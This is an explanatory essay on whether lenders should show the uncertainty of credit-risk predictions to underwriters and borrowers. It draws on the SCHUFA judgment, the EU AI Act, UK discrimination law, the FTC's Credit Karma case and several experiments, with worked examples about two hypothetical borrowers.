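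The benefit of seeing a model's reasons may not carry over to seeing its uncertainty. An underwriter who sees that a model has counted a steady job against an applicant knows what to check. If she sees that Ana's risk is "4.8% to 16.2%", she knows that the estimate is uncertain but not whether it is too high or too low. An interval might still help her decide which applicants to interview, and an interview could produce information that justifies an override.

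In the laboratory, loan specialists did better with "above 50" than with the full probability. That result may not carry over either, because those specialists had nothing to add to the model's prediction, whereas an officer who has interviewed the borrower may. The officer's knowledge is likely to matter most when the model has little data about a borrower, which is also when its intervals are wide.

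Showing uncertainty could make loans more expensive for those same borrowers. Woo and colleagues think that staff raise interest rates partly out of caution, and that uncertainty about the algorithm's recommendation may be one reason. In their model, staff mind some pricing errors more than others. Suppose an underwriter considers underestimating a risk three times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. She should then use an estimate that she thinks has a 75% chance of being too high. Ana and Ben both have a predicted risk of 9%, but this estimate would be about 11.1% for Ana and about 9.6% for Ben, so Ana would pay more.

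An interval would also do little to correct mistakes that don't come from misreading the model. For example, an officer who favours applicants from his own province could point to the lower end of the interval to justify approving them.

A lender could test this with few changes to its systems. The Chinese company already assigned applications to officers at random, so it could also choose at random which applications came with an interval. A trial would need about 12,000 approved loans with the interval and 12,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 9% to 8%. The company approved 28,198 loans in 2024. But officers who saw intervals on some files might become more cautious about the others, which would hide part of the effect. Showing each officer intervals on all files or none would avoid that, but 24 officers are too few for a reliable comparison.

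The default rate would also be a poor measure on its own, since it could fall just because staff refused more people. The lender would have to compare profit per application, and approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, to find out how many good borrowers each display had led it to turn away. It would also have to keep the paperwork for an override the same in both groups. Otherwise, it might repeat the slider trial and attribute the result to the interval.

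## The SCHUFA judgment and the rules on following a score

European lenders also face legal limits on how they use repayment predictions. The leading case is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. It began with a woman whom the court calls OQ.

A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its business customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which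 asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. If the score were only preparation for the lender's decision, the bureau would fall outside this rule.

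The court wanted to close a gap. If the lender alone made a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the logic of the score to the applicant. The lender might have to, but it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

A bureau in this position needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she has explicitly consented. She must also be able to ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. The CJEU's judgment did not ban credit scores or require bureaus to show how uncertain a score is.

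### What "almost all cases" can prove

The judgment's only evidence that lenders drew strongly on the score is one sentence, which states that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan. The judgment gives no figures, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description.

This is evidence of reliance on the score, though it may be weaker than it sounds. If a bank calls a score "insufficient" because it is below the bank's own cut-off, the bank will refuse the applicant almost by definition. Some applicants may also have had incomes so low that an officer would have refused them without seeing the score.

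A high refusal rate among applicants with insufficient scores is not enough to show over-reliance. Suppose 100 applicants have an insufficient score and the bank refuses 97 of them. An officer reading the files without the score would have refused 60 and approved 40, including the three whom the bank approved. The bank therefore followed the score in 37 of 40 disagreements, or 92.5%. If those 40 applicants have an average default risk of 20%, and the officer can't tell which are safer, Ana and Ben's lender saves an average of €560 with each refusal and should have refused all 40. If their average risk is 9%, each refusal costs the lender an average of €188, even though the refusal rate is still 97%.

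German courts have since disagreed about how much an applicant must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a regional court in Bamberg concluded in March 2025 that the score had been decisive, based on the score's commercial use and letters from banks. Four months later, a higher court in Munich took the stricter view that an applicant cannot stop the scoring without showing that a decision rested mainly on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score*, 2025). This is hard to show because the lender has the records. Neither court's approach depends on whether the lender was right to follow the score.

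### What a reviewer can really change

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how much influence staff have over German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and people from SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers used the interviews to map who influences a loan decision and when.

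The banks' software combines the bureau's score with the bank's own data, such as income and account history, and shows the result as a traffic light. The front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan if the light is green and should refuse it if the light is red. Yellow means the result is unclear. The adviser then passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the software.

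Staff can also bypass the software. One banker described a home loan for parents on parental leave, which an employee had worked out by hand. Another described a man whom the software would have treated as having no income, although his severance pay would easily last the ten months until his pension began. But this freedom can hurt applicants too. An adviser to business customers said that colleagues sometimes rejected a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry.

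These accounts seem to contradict the claim that an insufficient score nearly always led to refusal. Both could be true if bad scores mostly produce red lights and staff use their discretion mainly on yellow ones. Züger and colleagues don't report how often staff overrode the software or how those loans turned out, so they can't settle this. Their interviewees may also have had a reason to stress human judgement, since Article 22 restricts decisions made without it.

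Züger and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling to mean that a decision still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the computer's recommendation. The ruling is narrower, because the court classed the bureau's production of the score as the decision and did not specify how much a bank's staff must do for the bank's decision to count as human.

The study also found that staff with formal authority to depart from the recommendation may be less willing to do so if they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. Some staff mistook the software for AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules, and even some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what it could do.

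Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as good practice, and it does send unclear cases to someone with the power to decide. But they don't say that the colour depends on how much data the bank has on similar borrowers, so Ana and Ben might well get the same light.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the system's provider to give the lender instructions for use. These must state how accurate the system is, by what measures, and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

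Neither article expressly requires the system to show uncertainty for each applicant. A provider could report an AUC for all borrowers and a lower one for those with thin files, and the screen could still show 9% for both Ana and Ben. A lawyer might reasonably argue that nobody can interpret Ana's 9% correctly without knowing that it comes from only 100 borrowers, but the provider could reply that training or a general warning is enough.

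Making staff aware of automation bias also addresses only the mistake of relying on a model too much. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study relied on the model too little, so such a warning might have made their decisions worse.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems. That group includes credit scoring, as the law firm briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by Paul, Weiss confirms. Private lenders' systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. SCHUFA introduced its current scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Articles 13 and 14 may therefore not apply to that method for years, even if it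 counts as AI. The traffic-light software may never be covered, because the Act generally excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

The amendment also softened companies' duty to train staff who use AI. Companies previously had to ensure that these staff understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Züger and colleagues' interviews suggest that some bank staff need help understanding AI.

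### Who gets flagged as uncertain

A lender that acts on uncertainty will review people with thin credit files more often, because intervals are wider when there is less data. Suppose it reviews every applicant whose 95% interval includes the approval line of 11.8%. With data on 1,000 similar borrowers, it reviews applicants with a predicted risk from 9.8% to 13.7%, but with data on only 100, it reviews everyone from 6% to 18%. If predicted risks are spread evenly between 2% and 22%, the lender reviews about 20% of applicants with plenty of comparable borrowers and 63% of those with few, although the two groups are equally risky on average.

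Refusing these applicants would be worse than reviewing them. The lender would turn Ana away even though it can expect to profit from lending to her. Refusals could also fall more heavily on minority and low-income applicants, for whom Blattner and Nelson found a credit score less accurate, partly because of thin files.

*Unequal Uncertainty* examines whether such flags could amount to unlawful discrimination. Its 2026 version uses UK law and a hypothetical lender, without data on real applicants. The lender's model labels each applicant low-risk or high-risk, and the lender measures the uncertainty of a predicted probability *p* by its entropy:

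*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the predicted probability is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. When entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, the lender can withhold the prediction and let an underwriter decide alone, which the paper calls selective abstention. Alternatively, the lender can show the prediction with a yellow warning flag. The paper calls this selective friction because the flag is meant to slow the underwriter down.

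Entropy is a poor measure for this purpose. It is 0.44 for both Ana and Ben, because it depends only on the 9% prediction and not on the data behind it. It also peaks at 50%, far from most lenders' approval lines. With a threshold of 0.9, Ana and Ben's lender would flag default risks between about 32% and 68%. Selective abstention would therefore hide a 40% prediction from the underwriter, even though that applicant is one of the lender's clearest refusals, with an expected loss of €1,920 on the loan.

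Thin files can still raise entropy somewhat. If a model can't distinguish borrowers with a 3% risk from an equal number with a 15% risk, it assigns them all a 9% risk, and their average entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.44. This increase is small compared with the difference in reviews under the interval rule, so the paper's legal concern applies more clearly to lenders that use intervals than to those that use entropy.

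### Withholding the prediction or adding a warning

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits two relevant kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a lender can almost never justify it. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that a claim of direct discrimination is unlikely to succeed, because many things besides group membership affect how uncertain a prediction is. A claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

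Withholding uncertain predictions could create such a disadvantage, because applicants from the affected group would wait longer and depend more on which officer handled their file. Preventing wrongful refusals is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that withholding predictions achieves it and that no less harmful measure would do. The paper suggests better calibration, separate thresholds for each group, or a warning flag as alternatives. Setting thresholds by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination, but a lender could avoid that problem by basing them on the length of the credit file.

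According to the paper, underwriters probably wouldn't make fewer mistakes without a prediction. It cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage, but that study examined bail judges. Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment is more relevant. Their specialists did little better with the model's full probability than without it. Withholding the prediction may therefore barely reduce accuracy, but a lender would need evidence of a benefit to justify doing so.

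*Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that a warning flag is legally safer, because everyone goes through the same process and the underwriter still sees the prediction. It is uncertain whether the flag leads to better decisions. The paper's main concern is cases in which the model predicts a low risk, the flag appears and the underwriter refuses the loan anyway. She may have information the model lacks, but she may also be prejudiced or dislike uncertainty.

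A flag could harm thin-file applicants even if underwriters treated every flag the same. In the interval example, the flag would appear for about 65% of thin-file applicants whose predicted risk is below the approval line, compared with 20% of the others. If underwriters refused one in ten of these flagged applicants, 6.5% of acceptable thin-file applicants would lose a loan, compared with 2% of the rest. Asking for bank statements instead could lead to a better result. The paper calls for research on whether flags change override rates differently across demographic groups.

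UK data protection law gives lenders another reason to involve an underwriter. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lenders can fully automate most credit decisions if they tell applicants about them and let applicants respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These duties don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, and the government can define what counts as meaningful. A lender might add a reviewer and a yellow flag mainly to avoid the duties, even if the reviewer accepts nearly every recommendation. But if the reviewer overrides the model mostly to refuse flagged applicants with little credit history, the lender may face an indirect discrimination claim.

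The paper recommends that lenders log the uncertainty of each prediction, whether a flag appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Such logs would show how often staff depart from the model and for which applicants, information the SCHUFA judgment could not provide. To find out whether those departures were justified, the lender would still need to know who repaid.

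## Customers shown their own predicted repayment or approval odds

OQ, the applicant in the SCHUFA case, saw her score only after a lender had refused her. Other customers see a prediction about themselves before they apply or while they still owe money, so it can affect what they do next. A borrower who misreads a 9% default risk may become more or less likely to repay, whereas an underwriter who misreads it may make a poor decision about the borrower.

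### Borrowers who learned what a model expected of them

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this in a game with 566 people from Prolific. An investor had 10 units, worth 10 cents each, and could keep them or hand them to a borrower. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any number of them, with no penalty for returning none. All 566 played the borrower, and the researchers matched them with 25 people who had played the investor earlier.

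Participants first answered questions about themselves. A machine-learning model used 12 of the answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units, enough for the investor to gain by trusting them. Bauer and Gill had trained the model on students who played a similar game, and it was right for 63% of the students they had set aside for testing.

Bauer and Gill tested how people respond to a wrong prediction without lying to them. Before borrowers learned what the model had predicted, they stated how much they would return under each of the two possible predictions, and their answer for the real prediction counted towards their pay. One of the two predictions had to be wrong for each person. To decide which, Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours and assumed that people who scored at or above the median tended to return more than 10 units.

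Borrowers who saw no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. The table shows the averages for the other four groups.

| Who made the prediction, and whether the investor saw it | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Model, investor saw it | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model, investor did not see it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts, investor saw it | 13.77 | 12.03 |
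| Human experts, investor did not see it | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the model's prediction, a favourable one raised repayment by about 11% and an unfavourable one lowered it by about 25%. The change came mainly from people whose predictions were wrong, and correct predictions made no significant difference. Without a prediction, people who tended to return favours repaid 13.73 units and the others repaid 9.41. When the prediction for the first group was wrongly low, they repaid only 9.49, almost the same as the second group. When the prediction for the second group was wrongly high, they repaid 12.46, about 70% of the way to the first group's level.

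This division into two types is rough. Among borrowers who saw no prediction, the survey question correctly identified who would return more than 10 units only 63.4% of the time. Participants also considered both predictions, and some may have given two different answers because they thought they were expected to.

### Why a wrong prediction might come true

Bauer and Gill propose two causes. Borrowers may anchor on the prediction when they judge how much they ought to return. They may also be using what psychologists call moral wiggle room, an ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. If an investor sees an unfavourable prediction and hands over the money anyway, the borrower can tell herself that the investor doesn't care about getting it back.

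The groups whose investor had not seen the prediction help separate the two explanations. When the prediction was favourable, repayments did not differ significantly by whether the investor had seen it, which fits anchoring. When it was unfavourable, borrowers repaid less if the investor had seen it. They also believed that an investor who had seen it expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. But borrowers reported these beliefs after choosing their repayments, so some may have given a low answer to justify their choice.

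Borrowers didn't use the same excuse when human experts had made the unfavourable prediction, and repaid 12.03 units, close to the amount without any prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that these borrowers felt they owed the investor something for ignoring an expert. On average, borrowers guessed that investors considered the experts right 73% of the time and the model 64%, but investors rated both at about 66%. This gives lenders a reason to be careful about telling a customer that staff approved her loan against the computer's advice.

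In lending, an effect like this could hide a model's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have a true default risk of 5%, but the model predicts 11%. Ana and Ben's lender approves anyone below 11.8%, so it approves them all and tells them the predicted figure. If seeing that figure moves their risk halfway towards it, 80 of them default instead of 50, and the expected profit per loan falls from €460 to €256. The model's error also appears to shrink from six percentage points to three. If the lender then refits the model to these loans, the new version will predict the higher default rate for similar borrowers, even though showing the prediction caused part of it.

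In the game, the model's AUC was 0.567 when borrowers saw no prediction and 0.603 when both they and the investor saw the prediction. With only about 120 borrowers in each group, that rise could easily be due to chance.

Real borrowers have less freedom to choose whether to repay than participants who earned about $3 in a single game. A default damages their credit record, and someone who has lost her job may be unable to pay, regardless of what she believes about herself. Bauer and Gill expect that a borrower with a discouraging score might pay late rather than stop paying.

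Some evidence from real loans points the other way. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) describes a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received notices that they could look up their FICO Score, a widely used US credit score. Late payments fell significantly in this group, and their scores rose.

This is much better evidence about how borrowers behave, but a credit score differs from the prediction in the game. People can raise their score by paying on time, so seeing it gives them a reason to pay, whereas borrowers in the game could not improve their prediction. Even if borrowers improved on average, a smaller group could have seen an undeservedly low score and given up.

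### Would a statement of uncertainty have helped?

None of the five conditions in the game told borrowers how uncertain the prediction was. Bauer and Gill suggest that lenders could weaken anchoring by explaining that a score is only a probability. That is plausible, but their results give it little support. Borrowers had to guess how accurate the model was, and their average guess was about 63%. They therefore already expected it to be wrong for more than a third of people, yet they still moved towards its predictions. Borrowers who thought the model was more accurate did not adjust their beliefs about the investor more than others did.

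Stressing the uncertainty might lower repayment in some cases. Among borrowers whose investor had ignored an unfavourable prediction, those who thought the investor considered the prediction reliable repaid more. If a lender tells a customer that her poor score was unreliable, she may see the approval as less of a favour. But Ana might find it easier to think of herself as a good risk if she reads "4.8% to 16.2%" rather than "9%". The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

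### "Pre-approved" customers whom lenders refused

Customers also see predictions about whether a lender will accept them. Credit Karma, a US company that offers free credit scores, recommends credit cards and loans to its members. In its complaint in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company told members between February 2018 and April 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for cards and other products, although the card companies had not approved them.

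For many of these offers, lenders refused almost a third of applicants. Sometimes they refused roughly a quarter of applicants because of problems such as bankruptcies or too little credit history. Applying also led to a check on the customer's credit file, which in many cases lowered the score of someone the lender then refused.

Credit Karma ran an A/B test in which it told some members they were "pre-approved" and others that they had "Excellent" odds. More people clicked on "pre-approved". The FTC redacted the size of the increase in its public complaint, but it alleges that the company knew the false certainty caused the extra clicks. The test is unusual evidence of how real customers respond when a company removes the doubt from a prediction. However, it measured only clicks, not whether either wording helped people choose well.

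Some of the emails included disclaimers that approval wasn't certain. One had a line below the "Apply now" button stating that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. The FTC also called that claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Other disclaimers were in fine print more than 20 lines below the first button. One of the company's own support staff told a frustrated customer, "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

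The FTC's final order, issued in January 2023 and lasting 20 years, bars Credit Karma from making misleading claims about a consumer's approval or odds of approval. The company must have a reasonable basis for any such claim at the time it makes the claim. It also had to pay $3 million and must keep records of its A/B tests and other user research for a set period. The order doesn't require it to show percentages or intervals.

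In the settlement, Credit Karma neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. In *FTC Agreement Allows Company to Maintain Focus on Helping Members* (2022), the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had settled to avoid disruption. It also pointed out that the FTC had not challenged the approval-odds wording Credit Karma had used since April 2021.

Early complaints gave little indication of how many people were affected. The FTC received about 30 complaints about the offers in the five years before it announced the case, and nearly 900 in the five months after. It later notified 497,425 people that they might be eligible for a payment, and sent more than $2.5 million to 50,994 people, or about $50 each.

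### Checking a claim of 90%

A customer who is turned down for a card after being shown "90% odds" can't tell whether the figure was wrong, because about one in ten such applicants would be turned down even if it were accurate. The company can check by counting how many of the applicants who were shown that figure were approved. If it showed 90% odds to 1,000 applicants and the figure was accurate, about 900 should be approved, and the number would usually fall between 881 and 919 by chance.

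If lenders approve only 680 of 1,000 applicants, the Wilson interval for the true approval rate runs from 65.0% to 70.8%, so bad luck can't explain the gap from the claimed 90%. The figure of 680 is an illustration based on the refusal rate of almost a third in the complaint, which doesn't state whether the offers with that rate were the same ones that carried the 90% claim.

A difference of this size matters to someone deciding whether to apply. Suppose a card is worth $25 to her, and applying costs her the equivalent of $20 in time and damage to her credit score. She can expect to gain $2.50 by applying if her chance of approval is 90%, but to lose $3 if it is 68%.

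Like a calibrated default probability, a claim that customers have a 90% chance of approval can be right on average and still mislead some of them. If lenders approve 95% of 800 applicants with long credit files and 70% of 200 with thin ones, they approve 900 out of 1,000, but they refuse 30% of applicants with thin files, three times the rate those applicants were led to expect.

The company also has to check the approval rate after it sends the message, because the message can change who applies. Suppose 100 people would have applied anyway and lenders would have approved 90 of them. If the promise of 90% odds attracts another 50 people, and lenders approve only 25 of those, the approval rate drops to 115 out of 150, or 77%. People's belief in the prediction would make it less accurate, whereas in Bauer and Gill's game such belief made predictions more accurate.

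Credit Karma argues that its interests match its members' because it earns money only when lenders approve them. This gives it a reason not to send members to lenders who will certainly refuse them. But the company still gains, on average, from sending an extra applicant with a 50% chance of approval, while the member bears the harm of a refusal.

Credit Karma now promises to pay members if lenders turn them down for certain offers, which gives it a stronger reason to predict approval accurately. For personal loans, it pays $50 if the lender refuses the member or offers worse terms. Counting only refusals, the company would pay an average of $5 per applicant if lenders approved 90% of applicants and $16 if they approved 68%.

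The company describes approval odds with six labels, from "Poor" to "Outstanding", but its explanation gives no percentages, so a member can't know how many refusals would prove "Excellent" wrong. For every label below "Outstanding", the company says it compares the member with other members who got the product. That isn't enough to calculate odds, which also depend on how many similar applicants were refused. If 90 approved applicants and 60 refused ones resemble her, her chance is 60%, however closely she matches the approved ones. The company may also use data on refusals, but its explanation doesn't mention any.

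### Explanations that made wrong refusals look right

A customer who is refused credit may want to know whether the lender made a mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, studied whether explanations help people spot such mistakes. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the study in February 2025. Four of the six researchers worked for the FCA. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific and paid them for correct answers.

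Participants imagined being each of five credit applicants in turn. They saw the applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. The algorithm rightly accepted one applicant, rightly refused another and wrongly refused the other three. In one wrong refusal, it used a debt collection record that didn't belong to the applicant. In another, it relied only on debt collection records and ignored favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

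The researchers gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined parts of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each case correctly.

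| Case | Available data | Important facts | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Refusal based on a single type of fact | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Average | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

Explanations of how the algorithm worked made wrong data slightly easier to spot, unless they included the rule. They made the other two errors harder to spot. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's reasoning start to check whether it followed its rule and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. The effect of adding the rule fits this idea, but the experiment wasn't designed to find the cause.

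The most accurate group was the least confident. Among people who saw only the available data, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. They were also the least likely to say that they had enough information. A lender that chose an explanation based on which one customers said they liked could therefore make them worse at spotting the lender's mistakes.

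The averages depend heavily on the choice of cases. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80%, higher than three of the four groups did. Real lenders presumably make fewer mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, with equal numbers of each type of error, the rates in the table imply that customers who saw the available data would challenge about 73 wrong refusals and 54 correct ones. Those who also saw the algorithm's reasoning and rule would challenge about 61 wrong refusals and 63 correct ones.

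The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The last two errors also depended on the researchers' own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment. Only the wrong data could be checked directly against the applicant's details.

None of the four explanations that Belton and colleagues tested showed how uncertain a prediction was, but an interval probably would not have exposed these errors. Suppose Ben's file contains someone else's debt collection record, which puts him in a group of 1,000 borrowers, 250 of whom defaulted. His predicted risk would become 25%, with an interval from 22.4% to 27.8%. The interval would be narrow but far from his true risk of 9%. Ben would need to see the data about him to catch this mistake.

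### What nobody seems to have tested

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows borrowers an interval around their predicted risk, or calibrated odds of approval, affordability or repayment, and then tracks what they do. In a related study, *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read about 32 loan decisions and chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer. They were judging for someone else, and the FCA experiment showed that feedback can seem useful without leading to better choices.

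*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) comes closer to the customer's situation. Participants played small business owners who could apply for loans repeatedly. Each application had a cost, and they could also spend resources trying to improve their qualifications, which might not work. Researchers could use the same task to test the effect of showing the model's confidence, since participants who know their odds can apply now, try to improve them first, or give up.

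A borrower may have more use for a measure of uncertainty than many underwriters do. The experiments with lay participants suggest that knowing a model is uncertain mainly helps people who have another source of information, and a borrower knows things about her job and plans that no lender has on file. She also has her own limit on how much risk to accept. Suppose Ana and Ben would each gain €1,000 from a loan they repay and lose €15,000 if they default. They should borrow only if their risk of default is below 1,000/16,000, or 6.25%. At 9%, both should decline the loan, even though the lender would approve it.

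Suppose Ana and Ben each have an unusually secure job, which the model doesn't know about and which halves their odds of default. Their risk falls from 9% to about 4.7%, so borrowing makes sense for both. It still makes sense for Ben at the top of his interval, where his risk falls from 10.9% to 5.8%. At the top of Ana's interval, the risk falls from 16.2% to 8.8%, which is too high for borrowing to make sense. She therefore has more reason than Ben to wait or get advice before she signs.

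The prediction can only be useful in this way if customers see it while they can still decide not to borrow. Borrowers in Bauer and Gill's game could only choose how much to pay back. A lender could randomly show applicants a percentage, an interval or neither before they commit. As in a trial with loan staff, the default rate alone could mislead, so the lender would also need to count how many good customers each display deterred.
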